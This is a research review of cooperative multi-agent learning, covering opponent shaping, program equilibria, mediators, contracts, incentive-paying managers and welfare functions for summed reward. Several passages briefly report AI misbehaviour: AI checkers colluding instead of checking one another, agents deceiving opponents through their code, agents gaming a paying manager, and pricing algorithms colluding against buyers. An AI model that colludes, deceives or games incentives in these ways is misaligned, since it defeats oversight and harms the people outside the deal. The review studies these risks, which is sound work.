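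Suppose the agent in the running example expects its partner to defect. If it cooperates, it gets 0, and from the partner's position it would have got 4. If it defects, both figures are 1. The totals are therefore 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, the same as a summed-reward learner would use. With equal weights and symmetric payoffs, the cooperative half of the method is a summed-reward learner that estimates its partner's rewards. Its goal is not purely selfish, and an own-reward learner can exploit it. In an experiment with the running payoffs, the cooperative half averaged 0.7 and its own-reward partner averaged 3.7.

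The full method therefore learns a second policy, whose objective subtracts the partner's estimated reward instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far its results fall short of what a cooperative partner would have given it. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the second policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and returns to cooperating.

With this switch, the agent and an own-reward learner together earned 5.99 a round out of a maximum of 6, compared with 2 for two own-reward learners. Any outcome other than mutual cooperation totals at most 4, so they must have cooperated almost every time and earned about 3 each. The pair also did nearly as well as possible in a Stag Hunt. In a Traveler's Dilemma with a maximum total of 20, they earned 16.8 when the agent learned during play and 19.3 when it had trained beforehand.

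Morri and colleagues also claim that two copies of their cooperative agent do better than agents that share rewards. The copies reached the highest total in all three games, whereas QMIX, an established algorithm that trains agents on their combined reward, reached it in none. This is weak evidence against summed reward as a goal, since cooperation is the dominant strategy for summed-reward agents in their prisoner's dilemma. QMIX probably failed there because it had difficulty learning.

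The method is also limited to two players with the same actions and similar incentives. It worked with unequal payoffs as long as both players faced a prisoner's dilemma, but Brafman and Tennenholtz's two games show that it can't work for every pair of payoffs. The training formula as written uses the partner's actual policy, although the method is supposed to work without it. The agent's own predictions could presumably replace that policy.

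Switching was less useful in a game where agents pick apples and clean a river so that more apples grow. The agent tried to freeze its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 attempts between two cooperative copies. The switching agent and an own-reward learner together earned 16, compared with 18 when the agent always used its cooperative policy. This difference may be noise, since there were five runs and the standard deviations were 2 and 5.

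None of these tests included a partner that knew the rule for switching. Such a partner could profit if the punishment were too short, as with Clifton and Riché's punishment blocks. To prevent this with the running payoffs, the punishment has to last at least half as long as detection takes.

### Would principals deploy a shaper?

Lu and colleagues' results for the repeated prisoner's dilemma come close to a direct test. The table gives the row agent's average reward per round:

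| | Against own-reward | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own-reward** | −1.98 | −1.52 | −2.14 |
| **LOLA** | −1.30 | −1.09 | −2.09 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.51 | −0.73 | −1.01 |

If principals can choose only between own-reward learning and LOLA, LOLA is better whatever the other principal does, as Foerster and colleagues claimed. If M-FOS is also available, it is the best choice whatever the other principal does. Two principals who both choose M-FOS get −1.01, almost the full value of cooperation. Neither would gain by switching to another method, whereas each would if both were using summed reward.

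The table favours M-FOS because Lu and colleagues trained it with two optimisers and reported the better result for each pairing. With the other optimiser, M-FOS and LOLA both scored about −1, so it is less certain than the table suggests that M-FOS can exploit LOLA. Zhou and colleagues also object that M-FOS has to practise against partners whose learning it can restart repeatedly. A rival company would be unlikely to allow that, so a principal would have to train its agent against substitutes and hope that the rival's agent learned in the same way.

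Advantage Alignment instead uses the other agents' advantages during training, as Piche and colleagues acknowledge, and these depend on those agents' rewards. A principal that doesn't know those rewards can train its agent against copies of that agent, whose rewards it does know. Once trained, the agent needs only its own observations. But its real partner may have different rewards from the copies.

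The results also depend on details of the training. In tests with three seeds, Piche and colleagues removed the comparison between games with the same random draws, and the average score in Trust-and-Split fell from 41.3 to 27.0, about what two greedy agents earn. In Split No-Comm, scores fell from 111.4 to 82.7, again the greedy level, when agents no longer practised against earlier versions of themselves. A principal that gets these details right has some reason to keep the trained agent, since pairs of Advantage Alignment agents were an equilibrium on the average scores in Trust-and-Split.

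In other games, shaping can lead to heavy losses if both sides try it. Lu and colleagues tested a version of Chicken in which a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 and the other loses 1, but a crash costs each of them 100. Against an own-reward learner, LOLA learned to go straight and force its partner to swerve, which earned it 0.94. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96.

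In this game, the agent that committed itself first had the advantage. When M-FOS had to start from a random policy, LOLA was already going straight after one update, and M-FOS scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could choose its opening policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

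## Can commitments, payments or rules make the sum worth adopting?

In Chicken, the driver who commits first gains at the other's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, commitments can help both principals if each depends on the other. Payments between the principals, or an authority that sets rules for them, can also remove the gain from deploying an own-reward learner.

### Programs that read each other's code

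In a program game, each principal submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before choosing an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 called a Nash equilibrium between submitted programs a program equilibrium. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. In the running example, two principals who submit it get 3 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the principal who switched gets at most 1.

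Principals can use the same idea when they choose a learner. Suppose a principal can commit to deploying a summed-reward learner if the other verifiably does so in return, and an own-reward learner otherwise. The table gives the row principal's payoff:

| | Other deploys summed-reward | Other deploys own-reward | Other commits conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deploy summed-reward** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
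| **Deploy own-reward** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Commit conditionally** | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Two conditional adopters get 3 each, and either would drop to 1 by switching to own reward. Against an own-reward learner, conditional adoption does as well as own reward. It does worse only against an unconditional adopter, because it gives up the chance to exploit that adopter. A principal should therefore prefer conditional adoption to own reward unless unconditional adopters are more than twice as common as conditional ones.

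Two problems remain. It is still an equilibrium for both principals to deploy own-reward learners, because neither gains by committing alone. Also, an unconditional adopter among conditional adopters earns 3, just as they do, so unconditional adopters can become more common by random drift until exploiting them is worthwhile. The same can happen in a population of tit-for-tat players.

### Recognising a different program

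Exact matching is fragile because one extra comment in the code would make two otherwise identical programs defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds managed by AI that would both gain by giving to a shared cause instead of to their own towns. Each fund's program would probably contain code for its own causes, so the programs would not match.

A sturdier program cooperates outright 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that action. When the program plays against a copy of itself, each simulation can start another, but every program in the chain has a 1% chance of ending it by cooperating outright. The chain has an average length of 100, and every program above the last one copies its cooperation.

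A partner that always defects earns 1.03 on average against this program. One that cooperates with probability p earns 1.03 + 1.97p on average, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns 3. The partner can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input both times.

Another kind of program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. Duclaux and colleagues cite a proof that two such programs cooperate with each other if the maximum is large enough, even though their reasoning looks circular. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the simulating program and the proof-based ones also cooperate with each other. Principals therefore don't have to agree in advance on a program, or even on whether it should use simulation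 or proof.

Larger groups are harder because the simulations can multiply without end. With three programs, each has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) extends the method to more players, but achieves the full range of cooperative outcomes only if the programs share random numbers.

### What principals would have to verify

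In a 2013 tournament where programs could read their opponents' code, program analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored that code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). A later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

Language models are better at reading programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% after they scrambled all the names.

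That may be accurate enough. Suppose a program cooperates whenever it judges that its partner will, and is right with probability a. A cooperating partner earns 3a and a defecting one earns 4 − 3a, so cooperating earns more if a is above two thirds. But a program may cooperate with an unconditional cooperator and still defect against the program reading it, and principals may write code meant to mislead. It is mildly reassuring that when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told agents to deceive opponents through their code, the agents did not earn much more than their opponents.

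A trained neural network is harder to read than a short program, so a rival might only be able to query it or know which family of models it came from. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial information and find, in prisoner's dilemma experiments, that more transparency increases both the cooperation that equilibria can sustain and the cooperation that evolves. They see this as a possible danger because AI systems meant to check one another could collude instead.

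Each principal also has to run the program it showed. A principal that can replace its program after the other has committed gains 1 by doing so. One solution is disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has done so before continuing. Suppose principal 1 irrevocably commits its agent to cooperating at least 50% of the time, principal 2 responds with 75%, principal 1 with 87.5%, and so on. Principal 2 loses 0.75 by taking its first step but gains 1.125 from principal 1's next step. At each later step, too, the principal taking it loses less than it gains from the other's next step. This works only if no step is known to be the last, because the principal due to take the last step would gain by skipping it.

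### Delegating to a mediator

Principals who don't want to publish their code could use a mediator, a third party that acts for everyone who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both principals if both delegate, and defects for a principal who delegates alone. If the other principal delegates, delegating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. If the other doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse, although both principals defecting without the mediator remains an equilibrium. The principals only have to trust the mediator to follow its published plan.

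*CoopEval* tested mediators with six language models in four social dilemmas. The models proposed mediators and voted on which to use. They achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation without any mechanism, 59% when they played repeatedly, 70% with a mediator, and 80% with binding contracts, which did best. In a simulation where users switched to the models that earned more, mediators and contracts both reached almost 100%.

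### Making the defector pay

A contract can change the payoffs directly. Suppose both principals in the running example agree that a defector pays the other player t, with the payments cancelling if both defect. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 4 − t. Against a defector, cooperating earns t and defecting earns 1. Cooperating is better in both cases if t is just over 1. With a payment of 1.5, the game becomes:

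| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Nobody pays if both agents respond to these incentives. In the harsher dilemma, where S is −3, the payment must exceed 4 because a player loses 4 by cooperating with a defector.

The principals could also make the payment depend on the choice of learner. In Trust-and-Split, the payment would have to exceed 10 a round for summed reward to be the better choice whatever the other principal did.

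Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, study contracts of this kind for learning agents. One agent proposes a set of payments that depend on what happens in the environment, and any other agent can veto the proposal. They prove that if every agent observes the state and the actions, and the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that excludes threats an agent would not want to carry out) maximizes total reward.

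However, the proposer can keep the whole gain. In the running example, the other player gets 1 by refusing, so the proposer can demand a signing fee of nearly 2 and finish with almost 5. The theorem fails if several agents can make proposals, although that would seem fairer.

Payments also have to be binding before play. Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracts with gifting, where agents can give away reward as they play. An agent has no selfish reason to make the gift once its partner has cooperated, so gifting leaves the equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma unchanged. Even binding payments don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player commits to them separately, according to a result cited in *CoopEval*.

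In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts led to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In three more complicated environments, agents trained with the contracting method almost always did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise total reward. The researchers had to design a suitable range of contracts for each environment by hand.

In one of these environments, slower cars approached a merge ahead of an ambulance. Each step of delay reduced the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by 1. Giving way lowered the cars' own rewards, so without payments they had no reason to agree to the outcome with the highest total. The contract allowed the ambulance to pay them for staying behind it.

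When a contract makes cooperation the best action, a principal can safely deploy a summed-reward learner but doesn't need to, because own-reward learners also cooperate.

### Sharing the rewards themselves

Principals can instead share income without specifying which actions count as defection. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, each player keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With the running example's payoffs, if the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 4s. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 4(1 − s) and defecting earns 1. Cooperation is therefore dominant if each player keeps less than three quarters of its reward. In the ten-player common fund, it is dominant only if each player keeps less than 30%.

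If everyone shares equally, each principal's income is the group's total divided by the number of principals. A selfish principal would then choose summed reward as the goal, because maximizing the total also maximizes its own income. Sharing also solves the two-road problem, because whoever takes the beach road gets half of the higher total.

Such an agreement requires a common currency and a way to enforce it, such as a court or a smart contract, which is code that makes payments automatically when set conditions hold. Someone also has to audit the agents' rewards, though not monitor their actions, because principals can gain by hiding income. With equal shares among ten principals, one that hides 1 unit of income gains 0.9 units. Rival firms would therefore have to open their accounts to each other or to an auditor.

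### A manager who pays the agents

A third party can supply the incentives instead. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) adds a planning agent that observes two learners, each maximizing its own reward, and gives them extra rewards or fines to raise the sum of their rewards. Like LOLA, the planning agent anticipates how the learners will learn from its actions.

The planner could pay each learner the other's reward, which would turn both into summed-reward learners. But with the running payoffs, this would cost 6 a round when both cooperate, as much as the game produces. Baumann and colleagues' planner spent less by rewarding cooperation while cooperation was rare, then punishing defection once defection was rare. The amount it had to hand out fell towards zero.

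The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation after 4,000 rounds without the planner, after 4,000 rounds with it, and after 4,000 more with the planner switched off:

| | Without planner | With planner | After it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| **Chicken** | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the Stag Hunt, temporary payments are enough because hunting together is already an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner has to stay even when it pays almost nothing, because the learners cooperate only while they expect the planner to respond to defection.

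A planner that only moved reward from one player to the other, and so needed no outside money, still achieved 91.4% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation dropped more, to 61.3%, when the planner had to estimate the learners' prospects from samples, and the average intervention rose from 0.77 to 3.31 a round.

An organisation that benefits from the agents' success might fund a manager. Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville (2024), in *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives*, simulated three factories that all preferred the cheaper of two suppliers, although it couldn't serve them all on time. A manager paid them to spread their orders, which raised their average reward by 22% before payments. The payments were only about 7% of the improvement.

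*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) trained a manager to maximise total reward in a version of the Coin Game while paying as little subsidy as possible. The manager achieved a much higher total than a hand-written payment scheme that cost the same. It pays for observed outcomes and never fines anyone, so the agents' owners have little reason to refuse it.

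Akatsuka and colleagues warn, however, that their manager assumes simple learners and that cleverer agents might exploit it. For instance, an agent could defect until the manager paid it to stop.

A manager also needs to know what the agents gain. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can learn a good deal by varying payments and watching how the agents respond. But this reveals only how an agent's own actions affect that agent. In the running example, an agent will cooperate only if paid at least 1, so the manager can learn that cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by 1. It can't learn that cooperating gives the partner 3, because the partner doesn't choose whether the agent cooperates. The manager therefore can't distinguish this game from one where cooperation helps nobody. The manager in the paper doesn't need this information because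 it has a goal of its own, but a manager trying to maximise the sum does. It could ask the principals, but they have a reason to exaggerate.

### Imposing the algorithm

An authority that controls a road, a market or an online platform can require everyone who uses it to run a summed-reward learner. This works only if the authority can check what users run.

The authority has to verify the rewards as well as inspect the code, because a principal could keep the approved algorithm and inflate its rewards, as in Shah and Marden's proof.

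Watching behaviour may be easier, but the authority then has to recognise a violation. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example, an exchange wants to outlaw a trading strategy that benefits its user but harms the market, and has difficulty detecting it. In the running example, a principal gains 1 a round by defecting against agents that obey the rule. If the authority catches one defection in 20, the fine must exceed 20 to deter defection.

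Traffic is a favourable case because positions and speeds are visible, so a rule that cars must let ambulances pass can be enforced without inspecting the cars' software. Ordinary journeys are harder because maximising the total reward requires knowing how much each passenger values arriving early, and every passenger would have reason to claim to be in a hurry.

A rule can also impose sacrifices that nobody would accept voluntarily, such as always sending the same passenger along the beach road. A platform is less able to do this than a government, since the passenger can leave the platform. Rival governments usually have no authority above them, so they would have to create one by agreement.

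In that case, the adoption problem returns when principals decide whether to join. Suppose ten principals consider a binding rule that everyone who joins must contribute to the common fund. If the rule takes effect among the other nine whether or not the tenth joins, the tenth does better by free-riding. If it takes effect only when all ten join, refusing leaves everyone with 1 instead of 3, so each has a reason to accept. But each can also block the agreement. The other nine gain 2 each from it, so a principal that threatens to refuse could demand up to 18 in total from them.

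## Would principals who want to cooperate agree on the sum?

A court, a mediator or a credible punishment can hold principals to an agreement, but the principals must still decide what it should require. In the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, mutual cooperation is an obvious choice because it has the highest total and treats both players alike. That total, however, depends on measuring both players' payoffs on the same scale.

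### The same game in different units

Suppose player 1's principal multiplies all of its agent's rewards by ten. The totals are then:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 30 + 3 = 33 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 40 + 0 = 40 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

Multiplying player 1's rewards by more than 3 doesn't change which policies are best for player 1, but it makes the total highest when player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. If both agents are summed-reward learners, player 1 learns to defect and player 2 learns to keep cooperating. With a multiplier below one third, the roles are reversed.

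A principal can exploit this by inflating its rewards, but the problem also arises between honest principals. Developers often rescale rewards just to make training more stable, so two developers could easily end up with scales that differ by a factor of ten.

Money solves much of the problem for firms, because profits in dollars have a common unit and a firm that gives up a dollar can ask for it back. Money works less well for people. An hour's delay may matter just as much to a poorer passenger who would pay only 5 dollars to avoid it as to a richer one who would pay 50. Governments that bargain over security or territory have no obvious common unit.

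### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the sum in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His utilities are numbers that describe a person's choices between gambles. If a player's payoffs in the running example are utilities, the player is indifferent between a guaranteed 3 and a gamble with a 75% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 0. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten makes both options worth 30, so the player's choices can't show which scale is right.

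Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the conditions of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem:

- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The group's ranking of gambles also follows expected utility theory.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group. If someone also finds it strictly better, so does the group.

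It follows that the group ranks gambles by the sum of everyone's expected utilities, for some choice of scale for each person.

Suppose, for example, that outcome X gives two people utilities of 4 and 0, Y gives them 0 and 4, and Z gives them 2 each. A coin toss between X and Y gives each person an expected utility of 2, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z. The group must then be indifferent too, by the third condition, and it must value the toss at the average of its values for X and Y, by the second. So the group must value Z at that same average, and can't rank Z above both X and Y just because it is more equal.

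The theorem leaves the choice of scales open, so it supports a weighted sum without fixing the weights. The exact weights matter less in some games than in others. In the running prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest weighted sum as long as neither player's weight is more than three times the other's, so two principals who could compare their interests only roughly might still agree to cooperate.

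Harsanyi's other argument imagines an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the group. With the original payoffs, the observer expects 3 from mutual cooperation and 2 from one-sided defection, so it prefers mutual cooperation. With player 1's payoffs multiplied by ten, it expects 16.5 from mutual cooperation and 20 from player 1 exploiting player 2, so it prefers the exploitation. The observer therefore has to know how being player 1 compares with being player 2. The philosopher John Rawls disagreed with Harsanyi and thought such an observer would choose to make the worst position as good as possible.

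### Objections to the theorem

Greaves cites Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen as questioning Harsanyi's second condition, that a group's ranking should follow expected utility theory. If only one of two people can have some benefit, the group may rank the two outcomes equally, but many people would still think it fairer to toss a coin than simply to pick one. The condition rules out ranking the toss higher, because a toss between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either.

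The third condition is doubtful when people hold different beliefs. Suppose two companies would both rather go to court than settle, because each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. The condition requires the group to favour the lawsuit too, although the companies can't both be right. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont for the view that the group should defer in this way to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs.

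Sen and John Weymark object instead to Harsanyi's conclusion, because utilitarians want to add up well-being, and numbers that describe choices between gambles may not measure it. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the objection to the claim that this kind of utility only ranks options, whereas Harsanyi needs the sizes of the gaps between them to mean something. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one. This defence concerns measuring one person's well-being, not comparing it with another person's.

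Many modern economists reject such comparisons. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, partly by using Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. That might in principle give two passengers a common unit, but it wouldn't help two companies, which have no happiness to measure.

### Who gets the gains

Even if rewards are measured in a common unit, their sum doesn't depend on who gets the gains. In the motorway and beach road example, sending the same passenger to the beach every day gives the same total as taking turns.

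The highest total can also leave a player worse off than it would have been without an agreement. Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, give this example:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 1.8 |
| **Defect** | 1.8, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

The highest total is 1.9, but it requires the row player to accept 0.1 in every round, less than the 0.3 each player can guarantee itself by defecting. If the players instead split the rounds almost equally between the two one-sided outcomes, each averages just over 0.92, and the total falls by only about 3%.

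A defender of the sum could reply that utilities already account for need. If an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, the sum of utilities is higher when the poor person gets it. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to the goals of a future AI system, similarly argues that intuitions about sharing goods are a poor guide to sharing utility. This may be a good moral argument, but it gives the row player's principal no reason to sign an agreement that yields 0.1 instead of 0.3.

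### Two alternatives to the sum

Economists who study bargaining have proposed other welfare functions. Most of them start from a fallback, which is what each player gets if the players fail to agree. Write V₁ and V₂ for the players' average payoffs and d₁ and d₂ for their fallbacks:

- The utilitarian rule maximises V₁ + V₂.
- The Nash product, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂).
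- The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂, choosing only among Pareto-efficient outcomes.

In the running prisoner's dilemma, the natural fallback is mutual defection, which gives each player 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player a gain of 2 over that, for a Nash product of 4, and no other outcome or mixture of outcomes has a higher one. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by ten multiplies its gains, and therefore every Nash product, by ten. Their order doesn't change, so mutual cooperation is still best.

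The egalitarian rule also fails under this change of units, but it gives too little to the player with larger numbers, whereas the sum gives that player too much. Player 1's gain from mutual cooperation now looks ten times as large as player 2's. To equalize the apparent gains, at about 2.6 each, player 2 would have to exploit player 1 in about 58% of rounds. In the original units, this reduces player 1's gain from 2 to 0.26.

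The Nash product has its own difficulty, because the players have to agree on the fallback, which is what each gets without a deal. Suppose two players divide 10 dollars and both have a fallback of zero. The Nash product is highest when each gets 5 dollars. If player 1's fallback is 4 dollars instead, it is highest when player 1 gets 7 and player 2 gets 3. Principals may disagree about whether the fallback is what their agents would earn as own-reward learners or what each could guarantee itself. Each also has a reason to improve its own fallback or worsen the other's.

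The sum is also easier to train on. An agent can add up rewards step by step, but the Nash product depends on the players' average payoffs. If two players take turns getting 4 while the other gets 0, each averages 2 and the product of their averages is 4. An agent that multiplied the rewards in each round would get 0 every time and never learn to take turns. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues chose the welfare functions for their experiments in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* largely for this kind of convenience.

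### When reasonable rules conflict

In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma like the running one, the sum, the Nash product and the egalitarian rule all lead to mutual cooperation. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* argues that researchers have tested their algorithms mostly in games like this, where everyone can see what cooperation means. Its main counterexample is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers:

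| | Other chooses Bach | Other chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach has the highest total reward, 5. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin gives the players average rewards of 3 and 1.5, and these have the highest Nash product, 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. Neither player is tempted to defect, since going alone earns no reward, but they would reach a different agreement depending on whether they maximize the total, the worse-off player's reward, or the Nash product.

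Welfare functions can still rule out some demands. Suppose the choice were between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers (1, 11), but no rule that treats the players impartially would choose it, because swapping the players' payoffs gives (11, 1), and both players do better with (15, 10).

Stastny and colleagues trained agents to play the concert game repeatedly. The agents used approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which maximises a given welfare function and punishes partners that depart from it. Some maximised the sum, and others maximised the sum minus a penalty for inequality. The table gives average payoffs over 40 training runs:

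| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both use the sum, same training run** | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| **Both use the sum, separate runs** | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| **Both use the inequality penalty, same or separate runs** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **One uses each** | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All these agents cooperated well with partners that followed the same rule, but agents with different rules got nothing, no matter which player had which rule. Even when each agent followed the rule that favoured the other player, they went to different concerts.

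The problem can arise even when nobody has chosen a welfare function. Stastny and colleagues also trained pairs of LOLA agents, which maximise only their own rewards. Pairs from the same run averaged 2.69 and 1.34, but agents from different runs averaged only 1.30 and 0.70. Some runs had settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on alternating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs cooperated without trouble.

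### Mistaking a different rule for defection

Agents that enforce different rules may end up with something worse than a failure to coordinate. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* tests this in a new version of the Coin Game, in which two coins appear at a time. The players can take the "cooperation" coin only by reaching it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can take the "disagreement" coin. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total reward. A rule that penalises inequality lets the player who benefits less occasionally take a disagreement coin.

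An agent that enforces the sum treats this as defection and punishes it. The paper scores each pair of agents from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (the best possible result under one of the two rules). Pairs in which both agents used the sum scored 0.82, and pairs in which both used the inequality penalty scored 0.95. Pairs in which the first player used the sum and the second used the inequality penalty scored 0.12.

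When the players swapped rules, the score was 0.92. The paper doesn't discuss this difference at length, but it is probably because each agent was following the rule that favoured its partner, so neither took anything that the other would punish. Self-interested principals, however, are more likely to choose the rules that favour themselves.

The proposed remedy is to give an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If its partner seems to be following another rule in the set, the agent picks again from the set at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the rules. When both agents' sets contained both rules, the score was 0.91. When only the second player was flexible and the first accepted only the sum, it was 0.69, still far above 0.12.

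However, a flexible agent ends up following the rule of any partner that won't budge. Stastny and colleagues show what this means for principals, using a simple protocol for the concert game. Each agent announces which rules it accepts, and the agents pick at random from the rules they have in common. If there are none, they fail to coordinate:

| | Other accepts only the sum | Other accepts only the inequality penalty | Other accepts both |
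|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept only the sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Accept only the inequality penalty** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Accept both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If the column principal accepts both rules, the row principal gets 4 by insisting on the sum and 3 by accepting both. If the row principal accepts both, the column principal gets 2 by insisting on the inequality penalty and 1.5 by accepting both. As in Chicken, each principal does better by insisting when the other gives way, so it is not an equilibrium for the two principals to accept both rules.

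In one equilibrium, each principal insists on its favourite rule one third of the time and accepts both rules otherwise. They then fail to coordinate one time in nine, and average 2.67 and 1.33 instead of 3 and 1.5. The loss is fairly small, but real principals would have many more rules to choose from, and therefore more ways to disagree.

### Agreeing on the rule may not be enough

Even if the principals agree on the sum before they train their agents, several outcomes may still have the same highest total. In the more familiar version of the concert game, the two players get 3 and 2 if both go to Bach, and 2 and 3 if both go to Stravinsky, so the total is 5 either way. One company's agents could learn to go to Bach and the other's to Stravinsky. Each company would see its own agents reach the highest total when they played one another, but agents from different companies would get 0 when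 they met.

Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. It is worse in repeated games, where the folk theorem shows that there can be a vast number of equilibria, each with its own threats. Two agents playing strategies from different equilibria may each mistake the other's normal behaviour for a deviation. Besides the sum itself, the principals therefore have to agree on how their agents will maximise it and what will count as breaking the agreement.

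The principals may also need to agree on how their agents form beliefs. Suppose one agent threatens to destroy 10 of another's reward unless it hands over 2. The target should comply if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the threat is real. If the threatener expects the target to put the chance at 50%, it may bind itself to the threat. If the target actually puts it at 10%, it refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which neither side wanted. If both used the same estimate, and knew it, the threatener could predict the refusal and would have no reason to bind itself.

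One objection is that principals who could agree on all this could build a single agent to maximise the welfare function, and would not need two agents or any punishment. This is a good solution where it is possible, and it puts the principals in the same position as the company that owns all the robots in its warehouse. But rival firms or governments may be unwilling to hand control to one system, and a single system is also a single point of failure. They might also agree on a general rule or a bargaining procedure without being able to settle every situation in advance.

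Another objection is that equilibrium selection is just one case of a wider problem, that an agent doesn't know enough about its partner. On this view, researchers would do better to build agents that can cope with many kinds of partner, including ones that make mistakes, than to look for the right equilibrium. The two approaches seem compatible. Agents that play well against imperfect partners would be useful, but even two perfect agents can fail at the concert game if their principals have not coordinated.

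It is also unclear what it means for an agent to maximise the sum if it has to punish, since punishment usually lowers the sum. An equilibrium can have the highest total only if the agents' threats work well enough that no agent ever has to carry one out. For some welfare functions and games, no such equilibrium exists. One example is a rule that always sends the same passenger along the beach road without payment.

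### People outside the sum

Two principals may agree to maximize the sum of their payoffs and harm everyone else by doing so. For example, the two firms whose price is 12 minus their total output together sell 8 units and make 32 with own-reward agents, but sell 6 units and make 36 with summed-reward agents.

Economists measure the buyers' benefit as the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. In this market, it is half the square of total output, so it falls by 14, from 32 to 18, while the firms gain 4. Adding the buyers to the sum would reverse the result, because the total for everyone is highest, at 72, when the firms sell 12 units at a price of zero, which is what they cost to make. The firms would then earn nothing, so they would be unlikely to agree to include the buyers.

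Sellers can reach prices above the competitive level without agreeing to maximize their summed reward. In algorithmic collusion, an idea that *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates to around 2015, independent pricing algorithms learn to keep prices above that level. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that automated repricing is widespread on marketplaces such as Amazon's, and that in simulations even independent Q-learners can reach such prices without communicating.

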